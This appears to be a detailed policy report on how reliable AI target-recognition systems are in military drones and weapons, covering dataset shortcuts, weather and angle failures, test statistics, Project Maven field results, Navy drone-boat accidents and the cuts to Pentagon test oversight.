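Synthetic aperture radar uses radio echoes to make images of the ground, in any weather and at night. In the late 1990s, US military research bodies released MSTAR, a set of such images of ten military vehicles. It has since been the main public test of software that recognises vehicles in these images. In the standard test, developers train a network on images taken with the radar looking down at 17 degrees, and test it on images taken at 15 degrees. Networks have scored about 99% on this test for several years. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) describes extended tests that use angles of up to 45 degrees, different versions of the same vehicle, or added noise.

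*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) measured how much of that 99% depends on the vehicle. Shaya blanked out the middle of every MSTAR image, in both training and testing, leaving only a 16-pixel frame of ground. A modern network, ConvNeXt-Small, still named the right vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Specialists have known since 2004 that the training and test images share the same ground. Shaya cites one earlier experiment in which removing the background cut a trained classifier's accuracy from 98% to 33%, and another in which swapping the background cut accuracy to between 50% and 60%.

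A newer data set allows a more direct test of how a change of scene affects recognition. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) describes drone radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of place. In its scene test, developers train a network on images from sandstone and bare soil, then test it on images from a city, a factory and woodland. Shaya ran this test with the whole image, only the background, and only a square around the vehicle. The table gives the percentage of vehicles that the network identified correctly.

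| Part of the image used | MSTAR, standard test | ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.1 | 96.8 | 22.8 |
| Background only | 73.3 | 75.6 | 6.9 |
| Vehicle only | 98.5 | 94.7 | 30.8 |
| Guessing | 10.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

In the new scenes, the network's accuracy was eight points higher without the background, so what it had learned about the ground was causing errors. But accuracy fell steeply in these scenes even with the background removed. *ATRNet-STAR* cites buildings whose shadows hide part of a vehicle and trees that add echoes. Some of this clutter remained in Shaya's "vehicle only" images, because the square around each vehicle was 80 pixels wide and a typical vehicle fills about 45.

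These figures probably overstate the danger for a weapon that only has to tell tanks from cars. The network had to name one of 40 exact types, whereas such a weapon would not need to tell two family saloons apart. The scene test also has fewer training images than the data set's standard test, about 20,000 instead of 68,000, but this cannot explain most of the drop, because the network scored 96.8% in familiar scenes after training on the same images.

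The angle of view matters nearly as much. Shaya trained networks on ATRNet-STAR images from some angles and tested them at others, always with 230 training images per vehicle type. Networks trained at a single angle scored 83% to 89% at that angle. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) explains that even a fairly small change of angle can alter which parts of a vehicle reflect most strongly. As a drone flies level towards a vehicle, its viewing angle steepens, so a weapon will have this problem during a single approach unless its training images cover all the angles well.

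### What large pretrained models have changed

ImageNet-C, a well-known earlier benchmark, measured this kind of fragility by applying 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital distortion to ordinary photographs, each at five strengths. Developers have since turned to foundation models, large networks that learn general features from enormous image collections and are then adapted to specific tasks. Gupta and Passerone (2025), in *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*, conclude that these models can still be vulnerable to distribution shift, noise and deliberate manipulation.

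The ATRNet-STAR results show more precisely which gaps have narrowed. They cover two networks of the same design, HiViT and SARATR-X. SARATR-X was first trained to fill in hidden parts of about 180,000 radar images. The table gives the accuracy of both networks in per cent.

| What differs between training and testing | HiViT | SARATR-X |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random split of the same images) | 86.8 | 96.4 |
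| Radar frequency band | 70.7 | 89.2 |
| Polarization, the orientation of the radio waves | 67.1 | 84.6 |
| Downward angle (training at 15°, testing at 30° to 60°) | 31.4 | 39.9 |
| Direction of view (training on one sixth of the circle) | 22.8 | 26.4 |
| Scene | 15.8 | 19.5 |

Radar pretraining raised every score. It also reduced the drop caused by a new frequency band from 16 points to 7, and the drop caused by a new polarization from 20 to 12. The drops caused by a new angle or scene did not shrink. A new scene lowered HiViT's score by 71 points and SARATR-X's by 77. Pretraining helped most with changes in the sensor, which the user controls, and least with changes in the surroundings, which are often outside the user's control.

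Shaya also found that SARATR-X relied more on the background than ConvNeXt-Small, which had learned from photographs. With the vehicle blanked out, SARATR-X scored four to six points higher than ConvNeXt-Small on both data sets, though the two were almost equally accurate on whole images. A buyer who compared only the usual scores would not notice the difference. Shaya suspects that learning to fill in radar images teaches a network a lot about the texture of terrain, but did not test this. *SARATR-X-v2* (2026) describes experiments with a successor on twelve benchmarks, but acknowledges that they do not establish robustness to a change of sensor, resolution or date.

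*Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues at Dutch and Swedish defence research institutes, 2026) also finds that, with camera images, even large foundation models lose accuracy on unfamiliar data, especially in niche fields. Some newer methods use models trained on pictures and text together, so a developer can prepare a detector for snow or night by describing those conditions in words. However, those models have learned mainly from ordinary colour photographs and may work poorly on thermal images.

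### Darkness, fog and smoke

People are harder for a drone to detect than vehicles because a person fills so little of the picture. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) added nine simulated effects, each at three strengths, to two public sets of aerial search-and-rescue photographs taken in clear daylight. They tested three detectors of different designs. They set each detector's confidence threshold on clear pictures and kept it fixed, as someone using it in the field would have to.

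Simulated rain had little effect. On one of the two image sets, even the heaviest rain made no detector miss more than 11% of the people it had found before. Low light was far worse. At the darkest setting, which kept about 4.5% of the light and corresponds to a dim dusk, none of the three detectors found anyone in either set. Changing the detection threshold would not have helped, because a measure that does not depend on it gave the same result. On 300 real night photographs from drones, the detectors found 2 of 759 people. The paper is a preprint by authors at a high school, but they have released the code and every result, so anyone with a modest computer can check them.

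It is hard to predict which conditions will impair detection. Simulated smoke and dust reduced image contrast almost equally, but one detector found 39% of people under one condition and only 6% under the other. A user who judges visibility by eye could easily misjudge what the software can detect.

Some experiments have tested whether developers can prepare a detector for conditions they expect. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) found that detectors trained only on clear images were the weakest and least stable in fog, and that adding foggy images to the training made them better and more stable. But the fog was artificial in both training and testing. Vinaykumar and Kamasani trained their detectors on milder darkness and recovered 6 to 19 percentage points at the strongest simulated level, though performance in other conditions sometimes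 fell. This training did not help on the real night photographs.

At night, an armed force would use thermal cameras, which do not need visible light but have other problems. *WiSE-OD* (2025) reports that detectors performed much worse on infrared images as simulated frost, fog and similar effects grew stronger. Reduced contrast seemed especially harmful, because infrared images have little contrast to begin with. The paper's training method made the detectors more stable.

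In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026), four modern detectors steadily lost accuracy as everyday photographs became more distorted. This supports the view that average performance declines gradually rather than collapsing at some boundary. A gradual decline can still reach zero, as it did in the low-light tests.

The effect of missing a person depends on the software's task. If a weapon is searching for people to attack, those it misses are safe from it. But if software is checking for civilians near a military vehicle, missing them may make the street look empty and the attack look proportionate. Vinaykumar and Kamasani call such failures silent because the detector gives the same output when it misses everyone in a frame as when nobody is there.

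The simulated effects in these experiments change only how the picture looks. Nothing in the scene collapses or burns, so the results provide little evidence about recognition among wrecked buildings and vehicles.

### Training on simulated data

Developers who lack pictures of war can make artificial ones. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026) explains that they often need to because military data sets tend to be small and sensitive, and public sources offer little variety. Artificial images work well as a supplement to real ones. Hofmeijer and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers added many simulated images of military vehicles to a small set of real ones. Detection improved, and more so when the simulated images were more varied.

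Replacing real training images entirely with synthetic ones is riskier. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) cites a test in which networks trained on images from the generator Stable Diffusion did worse than networks trained on real images, even after the researchers modified the method. It advises armed forces to use synthetic images only with great caution. *How Real is CARLAs Dynamic Vision Sensor?* (2025) studied traffic detection with a camera that registers changes in brightness. Training on simulated data alone gave worse results than training on a balanced mixture of simulated and real data, and performance on purely real test data varied roughly linearly with the share of real data in the training.

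In *Heterogeneous 2D/1D Signal Representation Fusion for Underwater Acoustic Modulation Recognition*, Qian, An and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier entirely on simulated data to sort underwater sounds into seven types of signal. It scored 95.3% on familiar simulated signals and 74.6% on average when the simulation introduced more noise, new stretches of water or new signal settings. On 2,100 real recordings from two trials in the South China Sea, it scored 91.1% and 94.9%, well above its average on the harder simulations.

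Other methods transferred much less well. The strongest competitor was 5 points behind in the simulated shifts, but at sea the best competing results were 16 and 23 points behind. The simulation correctly ranked the best method first but badly understated its advantage, so no one could have known from the simulated results alone how the weaker methods would perform in real water. Underwater signals have a regular structure that engineers know how to simulate, whereas a shelled street is probably less regular and harder to simulate.

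### Patterns that hide a vehicle

Bad weather can make a vehicle harder for a recognition system to detect, and an enemy can do the same deliberately by putting a special pattern on the vehicle's surface. Several groups have measured how much such patterns reduce detection.

*R-PGA* (2026) tested patterns meant to defeat recognition on a 1:24 scale model car under different lights. The score, average precision, runs from 0 to 1 and falls with missed objects and false alarms. It was 0.91 for a plain car and 0.28 for the car with the most effective pattern. With an older pattern, it was 0.23 in normal light but 0.82 in low light, so a pattern's effect can depend heavily on conditions the enemy does not control. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a pattern on a 1:18 model succeeded in 66% to 73% of cases against three groups of recognition models, less often than in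 simulation.

Scale models photographed at close range are weak evidence of how well a detector would recognise a truck from several hundred metres up. *R-PGA* also used an old detector, YOLOv3. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) included detectors that its patterns were not tailored to, and found that average precision fell by at least 47.1% on two sets of images. However, its physical test used only projected images.

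If a pattern that works against one detector also works against others, equipping drones with software from several developers offers less protection against identical mistakes than a commander might expect.

These experiments mostly measure how well a pattern hides a vehicle, which is more a problem for the attacker than for civilians. Civilians are in greater danger if a pattern or decoy makes the system classify a harmless object as a target, and the scores above do not measure that.

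### Changes in the middle of a task

A weapon must navigate as well as recognise targets, and its surroundings may change on the way. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tested 17 control programs for robot arms in a simulator, with table-top tasks such as putting a can of soup in a basket. Under normal conditions, the programs succeeded between 64% and 98.5% of the time. On average, success dropped by 26.5 percentage points when something changed during the task, such as an object moving or the camera failing, and by about 32 points when the change was made before the start. The programs that did best under normal conditions did not always do best after a change.

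Some programs made the grasping motion even after the researchers had removed the object, or reached for where it usually stood in training. A weapon making the same error would attack a place its target had already left.

Combined changes lowered success rates far more than the separate results would suggest. One program, π0.5, succeeded 70% of the time after one change in the task conditions and 92.5% after one change in the environment. If the two changes caused failures independently, its success rate under both together would have been about 65%, but it was 12.5%. All five programs in this part of the study fell to between 9% and 13% under that combination and two others. Testing one condition at a time can therefore greatly overstate performance in a war, where smoke, damage and movement occur together.

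The experiment also tested some remedies. Pausing after a change raised the success rates of four of the five programs by 19 to 28 points but lowered the fifth's by 16. Repeating the movements from an undisturbed run made all five worse on average. A missile in its final dive has no time to pause, though a circling drone may.

Extra training also helped. The researchers gave π0.5 ten demonstrations for each of eight training tasks, covering five types of change, then tested it on different tasks. Its average success rate rose from 48% to 70%. Most of the gain came from tests with obstacles in the path, where success rose from 20% to 96%. After a shift in the camera's alignment, success rose only from 8% to 21%, so even training for a known type of change does not guarantee that a system will cope with it.

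The experiments used robot arms on a simulated table and included no enemy, so their percentages do not apply to drones in battle. The results are still a reason to test combinations of changes before trusting a navigation system that has passed a test of each change separately.

### How a system can recognise the unfamiliar

A weapon can hold fire on unfamiliar objects only if it has some way to measure unfamiliarity. The simplest way is to use the classifier's confidence and reject any object that scores below a threshold. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) explains that this method assumes unknown objects will receive low probabilities, and that the range of possible unknown objects is too large for a developer to cover.

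Another method treats an object as more familiar when its raw scores are larger overall, information the classifier discards when it converts the scores to percentages. The farm machinery in the earlier example had unusually high raw scores, so this method would treat it as familiar and fail in the same case as the confidence threshold.

A third approach compares the new picture with the training pictures. The network turns each picture into a list of internal values, and the detector measures the distance from the new picture's list to the nearest lists from the training pictures. If that distance is greater than it is for nearly all familiar pictures, the detector flags the new picture.

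*TriScore* (2026) compared many detectors of unfamiliar objects on four sets of images. For each set, a classifier learned some of the categories and was then shown pictures from the others. A detector can pass an unknown object as familiar or reject a familiar one, and the usual measure holds one of these error rates at 5% and reports the other. On this measure, the paper's new method, also called TriScore, averaged 50%, a nearest-neighbour detector 49%, and a plain confidence threshold 51%. Years of work had therefore improved very little on the plain threshold in this kind of test. The threshold's error rate was 12% for handwritten digits, but between 55% and 70% for the three sets of photographs. The paper presents TriScore as more useful in other settings.

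A strict detector may reject images that the classifier would have identified correctly. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) used models trained on simulated radar images, with a nearest-neighbour detector set to flag about 1% of familiar images. When tested on closely related images from a slightly wider range of angles, the detector flagged roughly half with one version of the model and about nine in ten with another. Yet on average the models classified both these images and real radar images from the MSTAR dataset very well. A weapon that held fire whenever this detector flagged an image would often do so unnecessarily under such conditions, and how often would depend on which version of the model it carried.

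Filling in most of a library of vehicle images can make a network worse at recognizing the vehicles whose images are still missing. Shaya trained a network on radar images of 30 vehicle types at the angle used in the test, but included ten other types only at an angle 45 degrees away. The network correctly identified 9.0% of the images of those ten types, compared with 22.4% when no type had training images at the test angle. It assigned 89.5% of their images to one of the 30 types it had learned at the test angle, whereas random guessing would give 75%.

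The network identified 68.6% of the 30 known types correctly, so a tester who checked only those would have thought it performed fairly well at this angle. Shaya calls the errors confident misidentifications, which goes a little beyond the evidence because the network could not answer "unknown" and the paper gives no confidence scores. A separate detector might have caught some of the errors.

Shaya also suggests a remedy that uses the viewing angle, which a radar system usually knows, instead of judging the image. Software can check whether the library holds images of each candidate vehicle from nearby angles, and pass the decision to an analyst if it does not. This check is easy to run and should work well for changes in viewing angle, but the system has no similar measurement for a new scene or a new use of an old vehicle.

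Some errors would get past even a perfect detector of unfamiliar objects. Hodge and colleagues point out that a classifier may fail to learn an object that was in its training pictures, because the developers chose the settings that gave the best overall score. Any comparison with the training data would then show the object as familiar, even though the classifier gets it wrong. In the low-light tests, the detectors reported no objects, so there was nothing to reject. The system would have to detect that the whole picture was too dark to use, which is the kind of problem *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* tries to solve.

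### Civilians, combat scenes and secret data

The public data sets show very few of the conditions that make a battle dangerous for civilians, and none shows fighters and civilians mixed in a damaged street. MSTAR shows military vehicles on a grass field. ATRNet-STAR shows civilian vehicles that the researchers placed at set distances from one another, mostly on dry nights with light wind. One of the two search-and-rescue sets shows wilderness, and the other shows actors pretending to be lost or injured.

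*ATRNet-STAR* includes a test that combines its 40 civilian vehicle types with the ten military types from MSTAR. The best network identified 85.2% of the vehicles correctly. The test may not measure how well a network tells military from civilian vehicles, because the two sets of images came from different radars about a quarter of a century apart. A network could separate the sets by differences in the images that have nothing to do with the vehicles.

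To test whether software can judge if a person is taking part in the fighting, researchers would need a different kind of data set, one with pictures of people in combat and reliable labels for what each person was doing.

Armed forces keep their models and much of their data secret. Their systems may do better than public ones, since they can combine several sensors and collect images of the vehicles and terrain they expect to face. They may also do worse, because their data sets are often small and fewer outsiders can check for shortcuts like the one in MSTAR. A manufacturer's accuracy figure is not enough to tell whether a system does better or worse unless the manufacturer also describes the scenes, angles, light and mix of objects in the test.

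## Military tests and exercises

Armed forces can check a manufacturer's accuracy figure by running their own tests. In a developmental test, engineers check whether a prototype meets its technical specification, usually under controlled conditions on a range. In an operational test, ordinary soldiers or sailors use the weapon in conditions as close to combat as possible. According to the Project On Government Oversight's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* (2025), an operational test should establish whether a weapon is useful in combat as well as whether it meets its specification. In an acceptance test, the buyer checks that the units it receives match the contract.

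These methods suit machinery because engineers can use physics to predict how it will behave in conditions between those tested. If an artillery shell works at −20°C and at 40°C, they can be fairly sure that it will work at 10°C. Nobody can make such predictions about a trained classifier with the same assurance. In the search-and-rescue experiments, two kinds of simulated haze that dulled the picture almost equally had very different effects on the same detector. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, likewise note that mechanical systems typically fail in predictable and repeatable ways, while AI failures can depend on context and are hard to anticipate. Acceptance tests reveal little about the software because every unit runs the same copy and shares its flaws.

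### How many trials are enough

Suppose an armed force wants to show that a drone picks a wrong target in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attacks. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of no failures in n independent trials would be 0.999ⁿ, which drops below 5% at 2,995 trials. About 3,000 trials without a failure therefore give 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. A test plan that allows one failure needs about 4,700 trials for the same confidence.

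A drone that is only a little better than the requirement will probably not pass. If its true failure rate is 1 in 2,000, it has a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. Even at 1 in 10,000, the chance is about 74%.

A test result applies only to the conditions tested. Five kinds of weather, four kinds of terrain and three kinds of target make 60 combinations. Running 3,000 trials of each would require 180,000 trials, which would take nearly five years at 100 a day. If testers instead spread 3,000 trials evenly across the combinations, each gets 50, and 50 trials without a failure show only that the failure rate in that combination is below about 6%.

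An average failure rate can hide a much higher rate in one combination. A drone that fails 3% of the time in one combination and never in the other 59 has an average failure rate of 1 in 2,000, which meets the requirement. But a commander who fights in that one combination has a weapon that fails 30 times as often as the requirement allows. The 180,000 trials would also leave out any combination the testers had not thought of.

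The trials also have to be independent, and 100 flights past the same truck on the same afternoon are not. If testers fly in batches of 100 and any two results in a batch have a correlation of 0.1, then 3,000 flights provide only about as much information as 275 independent ones.

Testers can run some trials without a flight. A classifier can label 180,000 recorded pictures quickly, so the main difficulty in testing recognition software is getting enough varied pictures with reliable labels. In the earlier example of the town, 99% of alarms would be correct only if the false positive rate were about 1 in 10,000. To demonstrate that rate, testers would need to run the classifier on pictures of about 30,000 different civilian objects and get no false alarms. Browne and Bailey expect that some systems will need thousands of simulated sorties or test cases, and think better simulators have made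 this more feasible. But how much a simulated trial reveals depends on how realistic the simulation is, and the sea trials of the underwater classifier showed that realism is hard to judge beforehand.

Testers can instead ask whether the software does better than what it replaces. The US National Academies studied how the Air Force tests AI and concluded that users decide how much testing is enough as much as developers and testers do, and that users will judge a system against performance before AI. This standard can require far fewer trials when error rates are high. It helps less with rare and serious mistakes, because testers would have to measure two very small rates.

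### An Air Force program that was confidently wrong

Few results of military tests are public, and most of those come from officials' remarks, journalists and leaks. They are not a fair sample of all tests.

In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, an Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target recognition program. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first used data from a sensor that viewed one surface-to-surface missile at an angle, then data from a different sensor used to look for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said that the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time", while its confidence was 90%. He blamed the training data.

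The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so Defense One's description of the change as a "subtle tweak" seems wrong. The result does not show which of the three lowered the accuracy. The angle alone could have lowered it a lot, as it did in Shaya's radar experiments. Simpson's 25% figure referred to data from a second sensor. Military Times has since described it as accuracy "in real conditions", but Defense One does not mention combat.

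The program's high confidence is more worrying than its low accuracy. A program that is usually wrong can still hold fire or pass the decision to a person when its confidence is low. If the designers had relied on this program's confidence, it would rarely have done either.

Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot, told Defense One that such failures occur when most of the training images come from one viewpoint or sensor. Makers of driverless cars can collect more images, but an air force may have plenty of overhead images and very few others. It cannot easily photograph Chinese or Russian missiles from every side.

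### What the public figures on Project Maven measure

More figures are public for Project Maven, which the US Department of Defense began in 2017 to find objects in drone video. It is now a decision-support system that combines satellite images with other intelligence and suggests targets to people. Many of the details come from *Project Maven*, a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) and The Economist's *Point, click, destroy* (2026) both review the book, so they are not independent of each other. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* covers the first trials, and *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* summarises a Bloomberg report from February 2024.

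| Place and time | Measure | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle East, December 2017 | People, vehicles and buildings identified correctly | About 80% after a week | Trajectory Magazine |
| Somalia, early use from 2017 | Detections that were wrong | More than half | Kraus |
| Afghanistan, then the Philippines | Success rate of the same models | 70%, then 30% | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Tests with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, reported in 2024 | Objects identified correctly | Maven about 60%, human analysts 84% | *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* |
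| Ukraine, long after the system's introduction there | Wrong detections per square kilometre | Ten | *Point, click, destroy* |

The first two results can both be true of a single program. A detector can find 80% of the vehicles in a video and still raise more false alarms than correct ones if the objects it looks for are rare, as they were in the town example.

The fall from 70% to 30% in the Philippines fits the laboratory evidence on backgrounds. The models had learned to find people against dusty yellow ground in Afghanistan, but in the Philippines people walked in front of thick green jungle. Manson also reports that the models had trouble with snow in Ukraine and with Russian tanks whose turrets had blown off.

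The gap between Maven's 60% and the human analysts' 84% is wide enough that a test need not be large to detect it. With about 55 pictures each, testers would detect it four times out of five. But neither percentage shows how often Maven or the analysts labelled something harmless as a target, the error that matters most for civilians.

At ten wrong detections per square kilometre, a system would produce 3,000 in an area of 20 by 15 kilometres. On its busiest day in 2022, the 18th Airborne Corps passed 267 possible targets to Ukraine with Maven's help, according to Kraus. If the error rate was similar then, people had to discard a great many detections. A weapon without human checks would need a much stricter detection threshold, and would miss more real targets as a result.

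Developers have replaced these versions of Maven many times, so the figures are out of date. They are still evidence that a system's performance in one country is a poor guide to its performance in another.

The way developers choose software can also inflate a test score. In 2021 and 2022, the Maven team reduced more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine. If 1,500 programs each had a true accuracy of 70% and labeled 100 pictures, the best would score roughly 84% by luck alone. The selected programs therefore need a new test on pictures that were not used to select them.

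Militaries often run exercises to show that their equipment works together rather than to measure its error rate. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes one in North Carolina in 2020. Software scanned satellite images and proposed a target, a decommissioned tank. Soldiers confirmed it, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. The exercise showed that the process could work from image to launcher, but one success in one trial is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any success rate above 5%.

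In 2025, an Air Force exercise called DASH-2 tested software that plans attacks on targets people have already chosen. ThreatBeat's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* reports that human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes and AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, but not all the AI plans would have worked. The tools were about 400 times faster per plan, not counting the time people need to find the bad ones. If an officer takes two minutes to check each plan, checking ten takes 20 minutes, which is longer than the staff took to write three.

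### Two accidents with uncrewed boats

The US Navy had two accidents in 2025 with boats built to operate without a crew. Neither involved a weapon or a mistaken target.

On 23 June, a support boat was towing an uncrewed boat out of a harbour in California when the uncrewed boat's engine started. The uncrewed boat accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. In DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, a Navy spokesperson attributed the accident to an "inadvertent command", but did not answer when asked whether a person had sent the command or a technical fault had caused it.

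In July, during a test off the California coast, one boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, another boat hit it, went over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters obtained videos of the crash. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from a combination of software failures and human error, including communication failures between the boats' own systems and external autonomy software. The Defense Innovation Unit, which had bought technology for the tests, then indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product.

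According to the Navy, the boat in the first accident was under tow and carried out a command that nobody had meant to send. This looks more like the second Patriot accident, in which an operator put the battery into a state he did not intend, than like a machine choosing its own course. Campaigners have drawn a stronger conclusion than the evidence supports. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026), for example, describes a "rogue drone" that escaped human control for three minutes.

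The accidents matter because they happened in a fairly orderly setting, with no enemy. In April, the Navy unit that buys these boats had announced a successful demonstration of the software controlling one of the models. But components from different companies had to exchange commands correctly, and demonstrating one component in good conditions could not show that they always would.

### Whether each update needs a new test

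Developers and officers reasonably respond to these results that tests are meant to find failures. A Pentagon spokesperson told Reuters that the boat trials were part of a "competitive and iterative approach" between operators and industry. Simpson did not think the Air Force should give up on recognition software. A failure on a range does far less harm than the same failure in a town, and once developers learn of it, they can collect the missing data and retrain the software.

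A few days into Maven's trials in the Middle East, its software identified about 60% of objects correctly. After about a week and several updates, it identified about 80%. Conventional weapons do not improve this quickly after delivery. The team later obtained data from ship, port and infrared cameras to train software for hunting submarines. Maven did much of its early learning during real operations in Somalia and Afghanistan, while people checked its output. An autonomous weapon that learned in the same way would attack the wrong people and buildings while it was still learning.

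Retraining can also change values throughout the network, so 3,000 successful trials of the old version are not automatically evidence that the new one is reliable. An update can improve average performance and still make some cases worse, just as better images of some vehicle types made Shaya's network worse at recognising the others.

Repeating every test after each update would remove much of the advantage of fast updates. Maven went through 62 rounds of changes in ten months while US forces were using it in Europe, about one every five days. Some of those changes probably did not affect the recognition models, but if all of them had, running 3,000 trials for each round would have required 186,000 trials.

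Engineers can save some of this work by comparing versions. The new version can make a new mistake only where its answer differs from the old one's, so

new error ≤ old error + rate of disagreement

provided that all three refer to the same mix of pictures. Measuring the disagreement requires no labels, so an armed force can do it with fresh footage from the front. If the old version's error is below 0.1% and the two versions disagree on 0.05% of pictures, the new version's error is below 0.15%.

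Test results from before a software update give good assurance about the new version if the update is small, but very little if it is important. An update that raises accuracy on snow pictures from 30% to 60% must change the answer on at least 30% of them. The old results are then almost no evidence of how safe the new version is in snow, and the developers have to test it there again. They can check other conditions with less work by running the new version on a stored set of old cases, as long as they keep some of those cases out of training. If an update changes when the weapon fires or how its parts exchange commands, they need to run new trials of the whole weapon.

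A sensible rule would base the amount of retesting on how much the weapon's behaviour has changed and how much harm a mistake could do. A military can release updates faster for a map display that suggests targets to analysts than for a drone that attacks without human approval.

### Proposals for measuring readiness

The US Department of Defense has long rated new technology on a scale of nine Technology Readiness Levels, from basic principles at level 1 to a system proven in its operational environment at level 9. Browne, of the US Air Force, and Bailey, of the National Intelligence University, point out that an AI model could reach level 7, as a prototype in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. The scale also does not cover the quality of that data.

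They propose that an AI system should also have to pass five gates before forces use it:

- Alignment: its behaviour stays within the commander's intent and the rules of engagement. A loitering weapon, for example, must respect no-strike zones and ceasefires.
- Justified confidence: test results across many scenarios, including hostile ones, give good reason to rely on it.
- Governance: someone controls which version is in use, monitors its performance and can shut it down.
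- Data readiness: the training and test data are large, varied and accurate enough for the mission.
- Human readiness: operators understand what the system can and cannot do, and have procedures for using it.

A serious check of data readiness would probably have revealed the Air Force's missile problem before the test, because the training data included no views from above. The governance gate covers updates to a system. Browne and Bailey warn that a system that is ready when forces first receive it can become "un-ready" after retraining or as its performance drifts.

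The proposal depends heavily on where officials set the thresholds. Browne and Bailey accept that complete assurance of alignment is arguably impossible, and that deciding how much assurance is enough is partly a value judgement. They would ask decision-makers whether, for example, a 5% error rate is tolerable for the task, since the answer differs between a lethal weapon and a system that makes recommendations. A commander under pressure to use a new weapon may accept too high an error rate. Setting a required number of trials before testing starts would make that harder.

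Most test scores measure reliability, but testers could measure predictability too. Before each trial, they could ask the soldiers using the weapon what it will attack and when it will hold fire, and then count how often the soldiers are right. A weapon could score well on accuracy and still be hard for its users to predict.

### Fewer people to check the tests

In the United States, the armed services test their own weapons, and the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees the operational tests. Congress created the office more than 40 years ago. According to a statement from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025), Congress did so out of concern that the services were not testing weapons adequately and that it was not receiving the information it needed.

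On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to shrink from 94 employees to 30 civilians and 15 service members, according to Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025). In the Department of Defense memo *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he wrote that a review had found redundant and non-essential functions that made it harder to deploy the best systems quickly. He claimed the reorganization would save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025). According to the Project On Government Oversight, he also ended the office's authority to hire contractors, who had filled gaps in its expertise.

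Former officials told Defense One that the test office's second opinions might get worse but that safety might not suffer, since the services still conduct the tests. But Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025) reports that Senator Warren and Representative Donald Norcross called the cuts "dangerous". The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found that the changes had reduced the test office's capacity to oversee tests of 173 weapon systems. The posts cut included those of officers who assessed individual weapons. If the remaining 45 people shared the 173 systems equally, each would have nearly four, compared with fewer than two before.

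GAO's finding concerns the office's capacity and does not show that the office has missed any faulty weapon. The office's oversight also had gaps before the cuts. It covers programs above certain cost thresholds and others that officials designate, so it may never review a cheap drone or a software update.

Spending on the weapons is rising. The latest US defence budget request includes $54 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems, according to Kraus, and the $300 million saving is about 0.6% of that sum. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, has warned that rapid deployment of untested military AI could cause excessive civilian harm, Futurism reports. With fewer independent reviewers, the services that want to use a weapon have more say in whether it is ready. The lawyers who must review new weapons depend on the same test results. An office with 45 people also cannot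 closely follow more than a few systems if each has a new version every five days.

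## Combat use of drones that select their own targets

Russia and Ukraine have both tried drones that select their own targets in combat, and a United Nations report suggested in 2021 that such weapons had attacked troops in Libya. Combat use could show how these weapons perform in conditions that testers cannot fully reproduce, but armies at war do not publish how often they use a weapon or how often it goes wrong. The evidence therefore comes from wreckage, interviews and officials, most of whom speak for one side.

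### How jamming favours autonomy

A pilot steers a small attack drone by radio while watching its video. A jammer broadcasts strong noise on the same frequencies, and the pilot loses control. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes two Russian jamming methods, drawing on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Portable jammers protect a circle of 200 to 300 metres around a valuable vehicle or position, so a drone loses its link on the final approach. Larger stations cover much wider areas. Ukrainian jamming also frequently disrupts Ukrainian drones, according to the commander of Ukraine's drone forces. Hills and buildings can cut a link even without jamming.

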